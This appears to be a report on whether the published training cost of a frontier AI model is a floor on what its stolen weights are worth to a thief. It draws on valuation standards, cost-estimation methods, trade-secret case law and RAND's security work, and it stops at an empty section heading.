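# Training cost as a measure of what stolen AI model weights are worth

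## Model weights, training runs and the meaning of replacement cost

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Outside estimates put the computing cost of one training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs very little because they are stored in a computer file.

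People who worry about the theft of model weights often quote the training cost, and tend to treat it as the minimum a thief would gain. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a director at the US research organisation RAND, called frontier weights "worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars". He reasoned that a thief who has the weights can skip the spending that produced them. This argument infers what the weights are worth to somebody else from what they cost their maker, and the two amounts need not match.

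### What weights are

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and sends a number on to the next layer. RAND (2024) also counts biases, which are constants that units add to their sums, as weights.

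A model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, are useless at the start of training. The model makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can produce fluent text or working code. Engineers do not choose the individual values and would learn almost nothing from looking at one.

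A training run produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer disk. RAND also puts the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes. A file that large makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice, but it is still small compared with the data centre that produced it.

### How developers produce them

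The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of stages that often overlap.

To train a model, developers and the data workers they hire first collect text, images and other material, mostly from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. This can take a lot of labour.

Pre-training comes next and uses the most computing. For weeks or months, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet a good product.

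In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples of good work, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can be based on human ratings or, in mathematics and coding, on an automatic check of the answer. Teams alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive, and finds that since January 2025 a growing share of the improvement in AI has come from post-training and from extra computing when models are used.

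All of that work changes the weights, so a stolen copy includes the results, but it lacks much of what developers add later. Before release, they build a system around the model, with an interface, filters on inputs and outputs, web access, and software that lets the model use tools and carry out plans. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models and many other components. A thief who took only the weights of GPT-5 would have to build or borrow the rest of the system. Developers also keep fine-tuning a model after release to improve it, and a stolen copy would not receive those improvements.

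The cost figures in circulation match these stages only loosely. In this report, a "published training cost" is an outside estimate, or a developer's own figure, for the computing used in the final training run, which produced the released model. It excludes earlier experiments, salaries and data purchases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader measure when it puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at "hundreds of millions of US dollars", a figure that covers data, specialised labour and computing.

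### Why a copy is enough

Running a trained model is called inference. The computer loads the weights, feeds in the user's request and does the multiplications and additions layer by layer, without repeating any of the training.

According to RAND, someone holding stolen weights still needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has and how they connect. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The architecture contains much less information than the weights, more employees know it, and an engineer may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo added some machine learning skill to the list and called all of these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

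That is surely right for a single request. It is less clear for a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, because at that scale half a cent per thousand tokens becomes a substantial expense and the thief must also obtain the chips. The estimate also predates most "reasoning" models, which use more computing per question because they generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Even so, someone who wants to recreate the weights independently must first assemble the chips, the data and the algorithmic know-how, whereas someone with a copy can start at once. By 2024, RAND had counted one clear case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and a second that arguably qualifies.

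### Three ways to value an asset

Valuers have long had to estimate the value of things that are rarely sold, and they share a set of standards for doing so, the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC)'s *International Valuation Standards* (2024). This edition, in force since January 2025, recognises three main approaches. The IVSC's draft of the next edition, *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026), keeps all three.

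The market approach estimates the value of model weights from the prices at which identical or similar models have been sold or licensed, adjusted for the differences. Valuers should rely on this approach most when sales are frequent and recent, but sales of frontier model weights are neither.

Under the income approach, the valuer forecasts the money an asset will earn or save, then discounts it to a present value because later and riskier money is worth less. The IVSC recommends this approach when buyers care mainly about the asset's earning power. For model weights, the forecast would cover what the holder could earn by selling access to the model, or save by using it instead of staff or a paid service, minus the cost of running it.

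The cost approach starts from what it would take to obtain the asset some other way. It rests on the principle that a buyer will pay no more than the cost of getting something equally useful. The valuer works out that cost at today's prices and then deducts for obsolescence, meaning any usefulness that the asset has lost:

indicated value = cost of obtaining an equivalent today − obsolescence

Using a published training cost as the value of a set of weights is a rough version of the cost approach, without its deduction for obsolescence. The IVSC gives this approach significant weight when buyers could recreate the asset without legal obstacles, and quickly enough that they would not pay much extra to have it immediately. The approach also has a place when an asset earns no income directly and is too unusual for the other approaches. For intangible assets in general, the standards advise using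 the cost approach when neither of the others is suitable. Frontier weights fit these conditions poorly because they earn income, and a rival would need many months to recreate them and might well pay a premium for a model that works today.

When the three approaches give very different answers, the IVSC tells valuers to find out why rather than average them. That is good advice for weights too, because a large gap between the cost and income valuations reflects something about the asset and its holder that an average would hide.

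Valuers also have to decide whose value they are measuring. Market value is the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on, both informed and under no compulsion. It fits a thief badly because there is no willing seller, and because the IVSC requires an asset's "highest and best use", the use that gives it its highest value, to be legal. Investment value, or "worth", is the value to one owner or prospective owner, given that owner's aims. It comes close to what the rest of this report calls value in use, which is what the holder expects to gain from the asset after the costs of using it. Identical copies can have very different values in use to different thieves.

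### Reproduction cost and replacement cost

The cost approach comes in two main versions, and the difference between them matters a good deal for AI models.

Suppose a family's fifteen-year-old washing machine breaks down. The manufacturer no longer makes the model, so an exact copy would need a motor, a drum and a circuit board made to order, which would cost perhaps £4,000. A new machine that washes just as well costs £400, so nobody would insure the old one for £4,000. The reproduction cost is the £4,000 needed to make a replica, while the replacement cost is the £400 needed to get something equally useful by any available route.

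Valuers normally use replacement cost because, as the IVSC puts it, software generally derives its value from its function rather than from its "exact lines of code". Reproduction cost is the right measure only where a modern equivalent would cost more than a replica, or where only a replica will do.

The reproduction cost of model weights would be the cost of repeating the original work to get the same weights. Hardly anyone wants those exact weights. An exception might be a thief who plans to study a particular model in public use, say to find inputs that defeat its safeguards, since a different model of equal ability would be a poor guide to it. Most other users care about what a model can do, so the relevant figure for them is the replacement cost, which depends on what other models, sellers and methods are available at the time.

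A published training cost is closer to reproduction cost than to replacement cost, but it is neither, because it covers only the computing for one run, at or near the prices of the time. Valuers who followed the IVSC would raise the figure by adding labour, overheads, finance costs and a profit margin for the maker, and perhaps the cost of doing without the asset while somebody builds it. They would also adjust old spending for later price changes, remove unusual costs that a second attempt would not incur, and deduct for obsolescence, all of which may lower it. The definition alone does not settle whether the net effect is to raise or lower the figure, so the published cost is not obviously a minimum.

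### What theft leaves the owner to replace

If someone steals a builder's van, the builder has to buy another, and its price is a fair measure of the loss. The U.S. Code (2021) also treats unauthorised copying of a trade secret as theft, listing duplicating, downloading and transmitting alongside stealing and carrying away. But a developer whose model weights someone has copied still has the weights and can go on serving customers. It has nothing to replace, so replacement cost doesn't measure its loss the way it does for the van.

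In *United States of America v. Yu Xue* (2022), the Third Circuit considered whether the cost of developing trade secrets can measure the loss from their theft. Xue, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, sent about 200 of its documents, some containing trade secrets, to a company in China that she had founded with others. Both sides accepted that GlaxoSmithKline's actual loss was zero. Prosecutors sought a longer sentence based on intended loss, which their economist put at more than $1 billion and the defence put at zero. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's figure of zero. It held that neither the secrets' development cost nor their market value could be used as the intended loss without evidence that the thieves meant to inflict a loss of that size.

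The judges based their ruling on the thieves' purpose under the sentencing rules. They did not find that the documents were worthless to the company that received them, but they recorded that by the time of the arrests the company had made no profit and had developed and sold nothing with the information. A secret can be expensive to develop yet cause its owner no loss when someone copies it, and the thief's gain is a separate question.

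If the owner replaces nothing, "replacement cost" can only mean the money the thief would otherwise have had to spend to get an equivalent. Congress wrote this idea into the penalty for organisations that steal trade secrets. Since 2016 the maximum fine under the U.S. Code has been the greater of $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, including research and reproduction costs "that the organization has thereby avoided". The provision supports counting avoided costs as part of what a thief gains, but the words "thereby avoided" limit which costs count. A rival developer that cancels a similar training run it was about to pay for has avoided a real expense. It is much harder to say what a small criminal group has avoided if it would never have trained a model.

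### The question

A model's published training cost may or may not be a lower bound on what its weights are worth to a thief. If C is that cost and V is the value the thief gets from using the weights, the claim that C is a lower bound means that V ≥ C.

The word "cannot" means the claim must hold for every thief to whom people apply it, so one realistic thief with V below C is enough to refute the general version. C might still be a floor for a narrower group, such as well-funded rivals with spare chips. Showing that V is usually large, or that C leaves out much of what the developer spent, would not be enough to establish the claim. The owner's loss from the theft and the harm to the public if someone misuses the model are separate amounts that may be far larger or smaller than V.

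## How training-cost estimates are made

Developers seldom disclose what they spent on a training run, so most published values of C are outsiders' estimates. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues explain in detail how to make these estimates in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They work at Stanford University and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Many published estimates come from these two institutions.

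The paper compares three methods. The first adds the value the hardware lost during the training run to the cost of electricity. The second multiplies the time the chips were in use by a market rental price. The third covers the cost of the model's whole development, including experiments and staff. Estimates for the same model can be several times higher under one method than under another, and people who quote a training cost rarely say which method produced it.

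### Counting chip-hours

All three methods need the number of chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days make 21.6 million chip-hours. If the developer has disclosed how many chips it used and for how long, the estimator just multiplies. Otherwise the estimator works backwards from the amount of arithmetic in the run:

chip-hours = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600)

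Epoch AI uses a version of this formula, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips reach in practice, which is always well below 100%. The chips that trained BLOOM, an openly released model from 2022, reached 48%, according to Cottier and colleagues. Assuming half the true utilisation doubles the estimated cost.

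The total number of operations may itself be an estimate. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, Epoch's researchers work out the total from the hardware and how the developer used it, or from the model's design and training data. If neither is possible, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute they know, so the resulting cost estimate is partly a measure of how good the model is.

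### Amortised hardware plus energy

A developer that buys chips for a training run still owns them afterwards, but they are worth less because newer chips do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues prefer to estimate hardware cost as only the value the chips lose during the run.

They first work out what each chip cost to buy and install:

acquisition cost per chip = price of the chip × 1.64 × 1.23

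The factor of 1.64, an average over three generations of Nvidia hardware, covers the rest of the server's cost, including memory, ordinary processors and the seller's markup. The factor of 1.23 covers the network that joins the servers into a cluster. In a reference design for H100 clusters, this network makes up about 19% of the total cost, so the cluster costs about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.19) = 1.23 times as much as the servers alone.

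Next they allow for the chip's age when training starts:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The 0.14 is the yearly improvement in computing per dollar, measured in powers of ten. After one year a chip keeps about 72% of its value. The charge for the run is then:

amortised hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

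There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, so a chip that trains for a full year costs the run about 32% of its starting value. (The exact exponential formula gives 28%, and the gap is smaller for shorter runs.)

Nvidia's A100, for example, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Applying the server factor of 1.66 calculated for this chip and adding the network brings the total to about $30,600. A year later the hardware is worth about $22,200, and an hour of training uses up about 82 cents of that. A run of a million chip-hours would therefore cost about $820,000, before electricity.

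Electricity has its own formula:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power per chip × average share of rated power drawn × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

Cottier and colleagues assume that graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells, draw 75% of their rated power on average. The rated power includes the chip's share of the server's power. They add 10% for cooling and power distribution in the data centres of the largest cloud companies and 25% elsewhere. Under this method, energy averages 9% of the total cost and AI chips account for 44%.

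The method leaves out interest on money borrowed to buy hardware, the data-centre building, maintenance staff and payments for training data. It also counts hardware cost only for the hours the chips spent on the run, which leaves out any value they lose while idle. It therefore underestimates the cost of each run for a developer whose cluster is half idle.

### Cloud rental

The rental method is much simpler:

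cloud-rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The rent already covers electricity, networking and the cloud company's profit, but choosing which rental price to use takes judgement. Cottier and colleagues looked for a price that matched each model's chip type, likely deal date and most likely provider, which they took to be Microsoft for OpenAI's models and Google for Google's own. When they had no exact match, they used the nearest price. They normally used the rate for a three-year commitment, even if the developer needed the chips for only a few months, because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below list prices.

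Rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average. The researchers regard the rental method as an overestimate for most frontier models, because their developers own the hardware or have private deals for it. They recommend the method for tracking growth but trust it less for any single model. It still produced the best-known estimates. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper, confirms that Stanford's 2024 AI Index used the rental estimates.

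### Full development cost

The first two methods cover only the final training run. For the third, Cottier and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of everything from the first experiments to publication for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and Meta's OPT-175B, which was an attempt to replicate GPT-3.

The researchers multiplied the computing used in the final training run to account for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. Nobody outside the companies knows the right multiplier. They used a range of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, based on public information about a handful of models. They then added the pay of the companies' researchers, engineers and managers. This pay, including company shares, came to between 29% and 49% of the total. They left out the cost of acquiring data.

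This method comes closest of the three to what a developer has to spend to end up with a model, but is also the least certain. The authors do not yet recommend it as a default because it needs evidence that companies rarely publish.

### The several costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train by the amortised method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* gave $78 million, the figure people usually quote. The 2025 edition gives $79 million, adjusted for inflation. The $40 million and $78 million figures use the same estimate of chip-hours but different prices per chip-hour.

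Other figures for GPT-4 cover more than the final training run. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of its whole development at $90 million. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost in the four models they studied, so the full cost for GPT-4 would be roughly $140 million to $190 million. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. His figure fits the full development cost better than either estimate of the final run, although he may have meant something else.

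A higher figure still comes from *Report on frontier model training*, which puts GPT-4 at half a billion dollars in total. Its main evidence is the company's overall spending, including leaks that OpenAI spent more than $400 million on compute and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. That approach catches costs a bottom-up estimate misses, but it also sweeps in whatever else OpenAI was doing that year. (Buying the GPT-4 cluster outright cost about $800 million by Cottier and colleagues' estimate, but most of that hardware's value survived the run.)

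Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $30 million by the amortised method and $191 million by the rental method used in the 2024 AI Index, more than six times as much. The gap is stranger here because Gemini Ultra cost over twice as much as GPT-4 by the rental method, in line with the greater amount of computing Google used, but less than GPT-4 by the amortised method.

Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own chips, called TPUs, which it has never sold. Because there was no purchase price to use, Cottier and colleagues guessed that a fourth-generation TPU had a bare manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and that a GPU of equal performance would sell for about $12,100. They then took the geometric mean, roughly $5,200. Using the higher price instead would more than double the hardware part of an amortised estimate. The rental estimate avoids this problem because Google does rent out TPUs, but it includes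 Google's margin.

The $30 million figure may be close to what the model cost Google. But no rival could have bought TPUs at Google's production cost, so the $191 million rental figure is a better guide to what another company would have paid for the same computing. The rental figure also suits trade secret law better, because that law counts the costs a thief avoided.

An average ratio of two is a poor rule for converting between amortised and rental costs. Twelve models appear in both Epoch AI's table of amortised costs and the 2025 AI Index's chart of rental costs. The rental figure is 1.5 times the amortised one for Megatron-Turing and more than six times for Gemini Ultra. Of the twelve, all four Google language models released since 2022 have ratios of about four or more. Rounding in Epoch's table makes these ratios imprecise, but it cannot explain such a wide spread.

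### How wide the error is

Cottier and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by giving each input a plausible range and running a simulation. For models trained on GPUs, the true amortised cost has a 90% chance of lying between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate. For TPUs, the range is 0.2 to 5 times. For the two models above, that means $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra, so saying that GPT-4 "cost $78 million" implies more precision than the estimates have.

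Most of the uncertainty comes from chip-hours, which the researchers trust only to within a factor of three, and chip prices, which they trust to within a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs. Other guesses matter less. The researchers did not know when most training runs began, so they counted back from the publication date, allowing 60 days for testing and writing and, if the length of the run was unknown, about 33 days for training. Shifting these dates changed the average cost by 4% to 10%. Within the range they thought likely, assuming that hardware loses value more slowly lowered costs by 15%, and assuming that it loses value faster raised them by 10%.

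They could check their estimates against actual costs for only two models, both from 2022 and tiny by current standards. Meta's training log for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the amortised estimate $0.7 million, both too low. BLOOM's developers reported a cost of $3 million including experiments. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that it cost about $1.2 million. The rental estimate was higher, at $2 million, and the amortised estimate lower, at $0.8 million. The amortised method, which they prefer, was therefore too low both times. Two cheap models cannot prove a bias, but they give no reason to think that this method overestimates costs.

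### Working the sums for Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, so the implied price is:

$490 million ÷ 246 million H100-hours = $1.99 per H100-hour

This agrees with the rental prices Epoch assumed, which had a 90% range of $1.90 to $2.20. Across that range, the run would cost $467 million to $541 million.

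Epoch also priced the run by depreciation and electricity, and again got $490 million. Electricity accounts for only $25 million to $62 million of that, because Epoch estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours at a price most likely between 8 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The match between the two methods gives some support to the price per hour, but not to the number of hours, because both calculations use the same training run. Epoch derived the number of hours from what xAI had said about its previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how far xAI scaled up. It calls the company's statements "often vague".

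Epoch's separate estimate of the arithmetic, about 5 × 10^26 operations, provides a check on the hours. To finish in 246 million hours, each chip would have to average 57% of the H100's rated speed, which is possible but high. BLOOM's chips averaged 48% of theirs. At 40% of rated speed, the same arithmetic would take about 351 million hours and cost about $700 million at $1.99 an hour.

The calculation for DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, starts from better information. DeepSeek's technical report gives the chip-hours: 2.788 million on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The company assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

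2,788,000 H800-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek's report on V3 lists $5.328 million for pre-training, $238,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and $10,000 for post-training. The report states that the total, $5.576 million, covers only the official training of V3 and excludes the cost of earlier research and of trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

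DeepSeek's figure is the cloud-rental cost of a final training run, the same kind of number as the AI Index's $79 million for GPT-4. It has the advantage that the company could count its own chip-hours. Many people nevertheless read it as the price of building the model. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index lists it as "about $6 million" and notes that some reports have disputed it, arguing that salaries, hardware purchases and research made the true development cost much higher. Those reports are right about development cost, but they do not show that DeepSeek's figure is wrong.

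Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same price per hour, so the 88-fold difference in their costs is a difference in chip-hours. Published figures reveal little about how capable the two models are. Grok 4 itself is a warning against reading cost as quality: Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that although xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. (Transformer is a publication that covers AI.)

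### From GPT-3 to the costliest known run

The table compares the two kinds of estimate for models released between 2020 and 2025. Every figure is for the final training run. The amortised costs are in 2023 dollars, and Epoch rounds most of them to one digit.

| Model | Released | Amortised hardware and energy (Epoch AI) | Cloud rental | Source of the rental figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $2 million | $4 million | Stanford HAI |
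| PaLM (540B) | April 2022 | $3 million | $12 million | Stanford HAI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | $79 million | Stanford HAI |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million | $192 million | Stanford HAI |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | $50 million | $170 million | Stanford HAI |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | $30 million | $107 million | Stanford HAI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | none published | $5.6 million | DeepSeek, at an assumed $2 an hour |
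| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million | $490 million | Epoch AI |

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the record training cost in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that it has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) across 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time. Some articles give the interval as 2.0 to 3.1, which is the 95% interval from the paper's first version. Rental costs grew at about the same pace, 2.5-fold a year. This trend is more reliable than any single entry in the table, because an error that inflates every model's cost by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. The TPU guesses do affect the growth rate, which rises to about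 threefold a year when models trained on TPUs are excluded.

In 2024 the researchers projected the trend forward. GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023, and growth of 2.4-fold a year for a little under four years gives about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate, falling to about $560 million at 2.0-fold and rising to about $2.3 billion at 2.9-fold.

The start of 2027 is a few weeks away, and the database has no billion-dollar training run. Grok 4 cost more than the trend predicted when it came out, since growth of 2.4-fold a year would have put the record at about $310 million. But a year later the database still had no costlier run, and the trend had reached about $720 million. From GPT-4 to July 2026, the record grew about 2.1-fold a year, near the bottom of the original interval.

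A training run may already have cost a billion dollars without appearing in public estimates, because the companies most likely to have spent that much have stopped publishing the inputs that estimators need. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The chapter that included training-cost estimates in the previous edition no longer has a section on them. The highest figure in a database of training-cost estimates is therefore for the most expensive run that outsiders could price, and the true record could be well above it.

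Industry executives have given higher figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2024 that training runs costing around $1 billion were already under way, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 edition. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president, has said that training one frontier model costs $3 billion to $5 billion, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. Patel gave no method, and Cisco sells network equipment to data centres, so his figure deserves much less weight than an estimate others can check.

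Company budgets are more persuasive evidence. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That money also pays for experiments and for running models for customers, so it doesn't show what any one training run cost. Still, a billion-dollar run would take only about a tenth of that quarter's spending. "Hundreds of millions of dollars" may therefore well understate C for the newest models, and anyone who tests the floor claim with an old published figure may be using too low a number.

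## The case that training cost is a floor

People usually cite training costs in discussions of theft to explain why weights need protecting. They can do that without claiming that the weights are worth at least what they cost to train, so we need to check exactly what the best-known examples claim.

### What Nevo and RAND claim

In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo put training costs at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, and added that such costs were rising rapidly. He said developers also need things like algorithmic improvements and a great deal of training data (rumoured to be more than ten terabytes for GPT-4). He concluded that someone who gets the weights directly can "bypass at least hundreds of millions of dollars", and probably a lot more counting talent and infrastructure.

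This is a claim about spending that a thief can skip. Nevo went further in the remark that opens the episode, calling the weights "worth" at least that much. He was talking about insiders, and argued that the head of an AI company could not find 50 employees and be 98% confident in each of them, because somebody might bribe or extort them to get something so valuable. A rough order of magnitude is enough for that argument, but the remark still explicitly states a minimum value, and such statements are hard to find.

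His minimum of "hundreds of millions" is also higher than either of the costs he cites, which are $78 million and, for Gemini Ultra, just under $200 million. It must rest partly on costs those figures omit, or on the higher cost of later models. When Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models limits the value of stolen weights, Nevo answered that it depends on what the attacker wants them for. He said that newer models matter to a country competing economically, though a theft might still bring it "years of advantage", but that a better model released a few months later makes no difference to someone planning serious harm.

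In RAND's report on securing weights, Nevo and five colleagues cite the same two figures from Stanford's 2024 AI Index. They use them to show part of what it takes to reproduce a model without stealing it, while explaining why they chose to study weights rather than, say, training data. In that passage they conclude that weights are a good place to concentrate security, but they don't put a price on them, minimum or otherwise. They also write that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. Llama 3.1-405B cost an estimated $170 million to train at rental prices and anyone can download it, so by RAND's reasoning a high training cost does not by itself make a copy worth guarding.

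Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that other countries might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, but doubts that the weights have much financial value if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind.

None of these writers fully argues that V ≥ C, but their remarks suggest three arguments for it. People tend to conflate the three, though they apply to different thieves and depend on different assumptions, so they are better considered separately.

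### The developer expected to earn it back

One argument starts from the developer's decision to spend the money:

1. A developer pays C for a training run only if it expects the resulting weights to earn at least C.
2. Frontier developers know their market, so their expectations are a good guide to what weights are worth.
3. A thief gets the same weights.
4. Therefore the weights are worth at least C to the thief.

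There is a good case that a model is worth at least what it cost to train. A company can misjudge one model, but several competing companies are less likely to have misjudged nearly all of theirs while raising their budgets every year. Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much on computing in one quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2023, and companies do not usually increase spending that fast on a failing investment.

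The argument also fits the published figure unusually well. By the time a developer approves the final run, it cannot recover what it spent on earlier experiments. A sensible manager therefore considers only whether the model will earn more than it costs to finish, and the published training cost is most of that remaining cost. This makes the decision to go ahead evidence about C itself, even if the project as a whole loses money.

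What the decision reveals, though, is the owner's expectation before training. Suppose a run costs $300 million and the developer sees an even chance of a success worth $1 billion and a disappointment worth $50 million. The expected value is:

0.5 × $1 billion + 0.5 × $50 million = $525 million

The run is a good bet even though half the time it produces weights worth a sixth of what they cost. Something similar may have happened with Grok 4. Its training run is the most expensive on public record, but evaluators did not find the model markedly better than smaller ones.

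Defenders of the floor can reasonably reply that by the time a model is worth stealing, customers and testers have found out how good it is, so a thief can avoid the disappointing ones. In the example, a patient thief takes only the $1 billion model. If thieves choose this way, the weights they steal should be worth more than the average model, and the risk that a developer spends heavily on a model that disappoints is no longer much of an objection.

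But the $1 billion is what the model is worth to its owner. Some of that money comes from existing customers, a name that businesses trust, data centres that can serve millions of people, and the legal right to sell the product openly, none of which a thief gets by copying a file.

Premise 1 is also doubtful, because a developer gets more from a training run than weights. Its engineers learn things they will use on the next model, and its investors see that it is keeping up with competitors. A company could reasonably spend $300 million on a model that it expects to earn $200 million if it thinks the experience is worth another $150 million. The weights a thief copied would then be worth less than C even to their owner.

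### A rival can cancel its own run

The second argument doesn't depend on what anyone earns from the model:

1. The thief is about to spend C on training an equivalent model.
2. With the stolen weights, the thief can cancel that run.
3. A dollar saved is worth as much as a dollar earned.
4. Therefore the weights are worth at least C to the thief.

This is the best argument for a floor, and the one Nevo implies with the word "bypass". The law recognises the same kind of gain. Congress counts avoided research costs when it caps fines for trade secret theft, and civil courts have sometimes awarded victims the development costs that the thief avoided.

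For a thief who fits the premises, C may even be too low. A copy is available now, while a training run takes months. A copy also comes with proof that it works. If a $300 million run had a one in four chance of failing, and the rival would repeat it until it succeeded, the rival should expect to spend:

$300 million ÷ 0.75 = $400 million

The stolen weights would save it the whole $400 million, because somebody else has already taken the risk.

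Premise 1 requires a thief who would otherwise have trained a comparable model, with the money, chips, staff and intention to do so. A large AI company or a government with a serious AI programme might qualify. An extortion gang or an employee who steals the file would not, because neither was planning a training run that the theft could replace.

Even for a rival, the amount saved is the rival's own cost. If C_T is what the thief would have spent and A is the extra cost of relying on a stolen copy, such as adapting software to run it and hiding where it came from, then:

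V ≥ C_T − A

C_T may be well above or well below the owner's cost. Google may have spent only about $30 million on the final run for Gemini Ultra, while an outsider renting the same computing would have paid about $191 million. But a rival that starts a year later with better methods may need much less computing than the original developer did. Subtracting A also means a rival with the same costs as the owner saves slightly less than C, unless the time gained makes up the difference.

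Rivals may also keep training their own models after the theft. In the GlaxoSmithKline case, prosecutors argued that the stolen research platforms could help the Chinese company develop its own antibodies at lower cost, even if it was not copying GlaxoSmithKline's products. An AI company might similarly use stolen weights to generate training examples or check its own results, while still training its next model as planned. It would save something, perhaps a lot, but possibly less than C.

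### The published figure is too low to begin with

The remaining argument is the one people reach for when somebody questions the number:

1. The published cost, C, covers only the computing for the final run.
2. The developer also paid for experiments, staff and data, so the full development cost, D, is higher than C.
3. The weights are worth at least D.
4. Therefore the weights are worth more than C.

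Premise 2 is true, and nobody who estimates training costs disputes it. Premise 3 is usually unstated, and it is a stronger version of the claim in dispute. Without it, the argument only compares two costs and supports no conclusion about value.

There is a more careful way to use the omitted costs, which is to treat them as a margin of safety. At amortised prices, the final run for GPT-4 cost about $40 million out of a full development cost of roughly $140 million to $190 million. Suppose a sceptic insists that stolen weights are worth only a fraction of what it took to develop them. On these figures, C would remain a floor as long as the fraction was at least 29%:

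$40 million ÷ $140 million = 0.29

With the higher development cost, 21% would be enough. On this argument, C can still be a floor even if thieves lose much of the value. Using the $78 million rental figure instead leaves a smaller margin, and the argument fails for a thief to whom the weights are worth next to nothing.

But omitted costs count as a saving only if the thief would have had to repeat them. A second developer that knows which design worked doesn't have to explore every dead end the first one did. It often could know, because an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and take it elsewhere, as RAND notes. Developers often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a competitor can get much of the same material without stealing anything.

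Nevo's own additions, talent and infrastructure, don't fit this argument neatly. A thief who wants to sell access to a stolen model still needs engineers to keep it running and a data centre to run it in, so the theft saves only the people and machines that training would have required. The omitted costs do raise the saving above C for a rival that was about to build everything from nothing, but counting them makes no difference for a thief who would never have built anything.

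### Development cost in the sentencing guidelines

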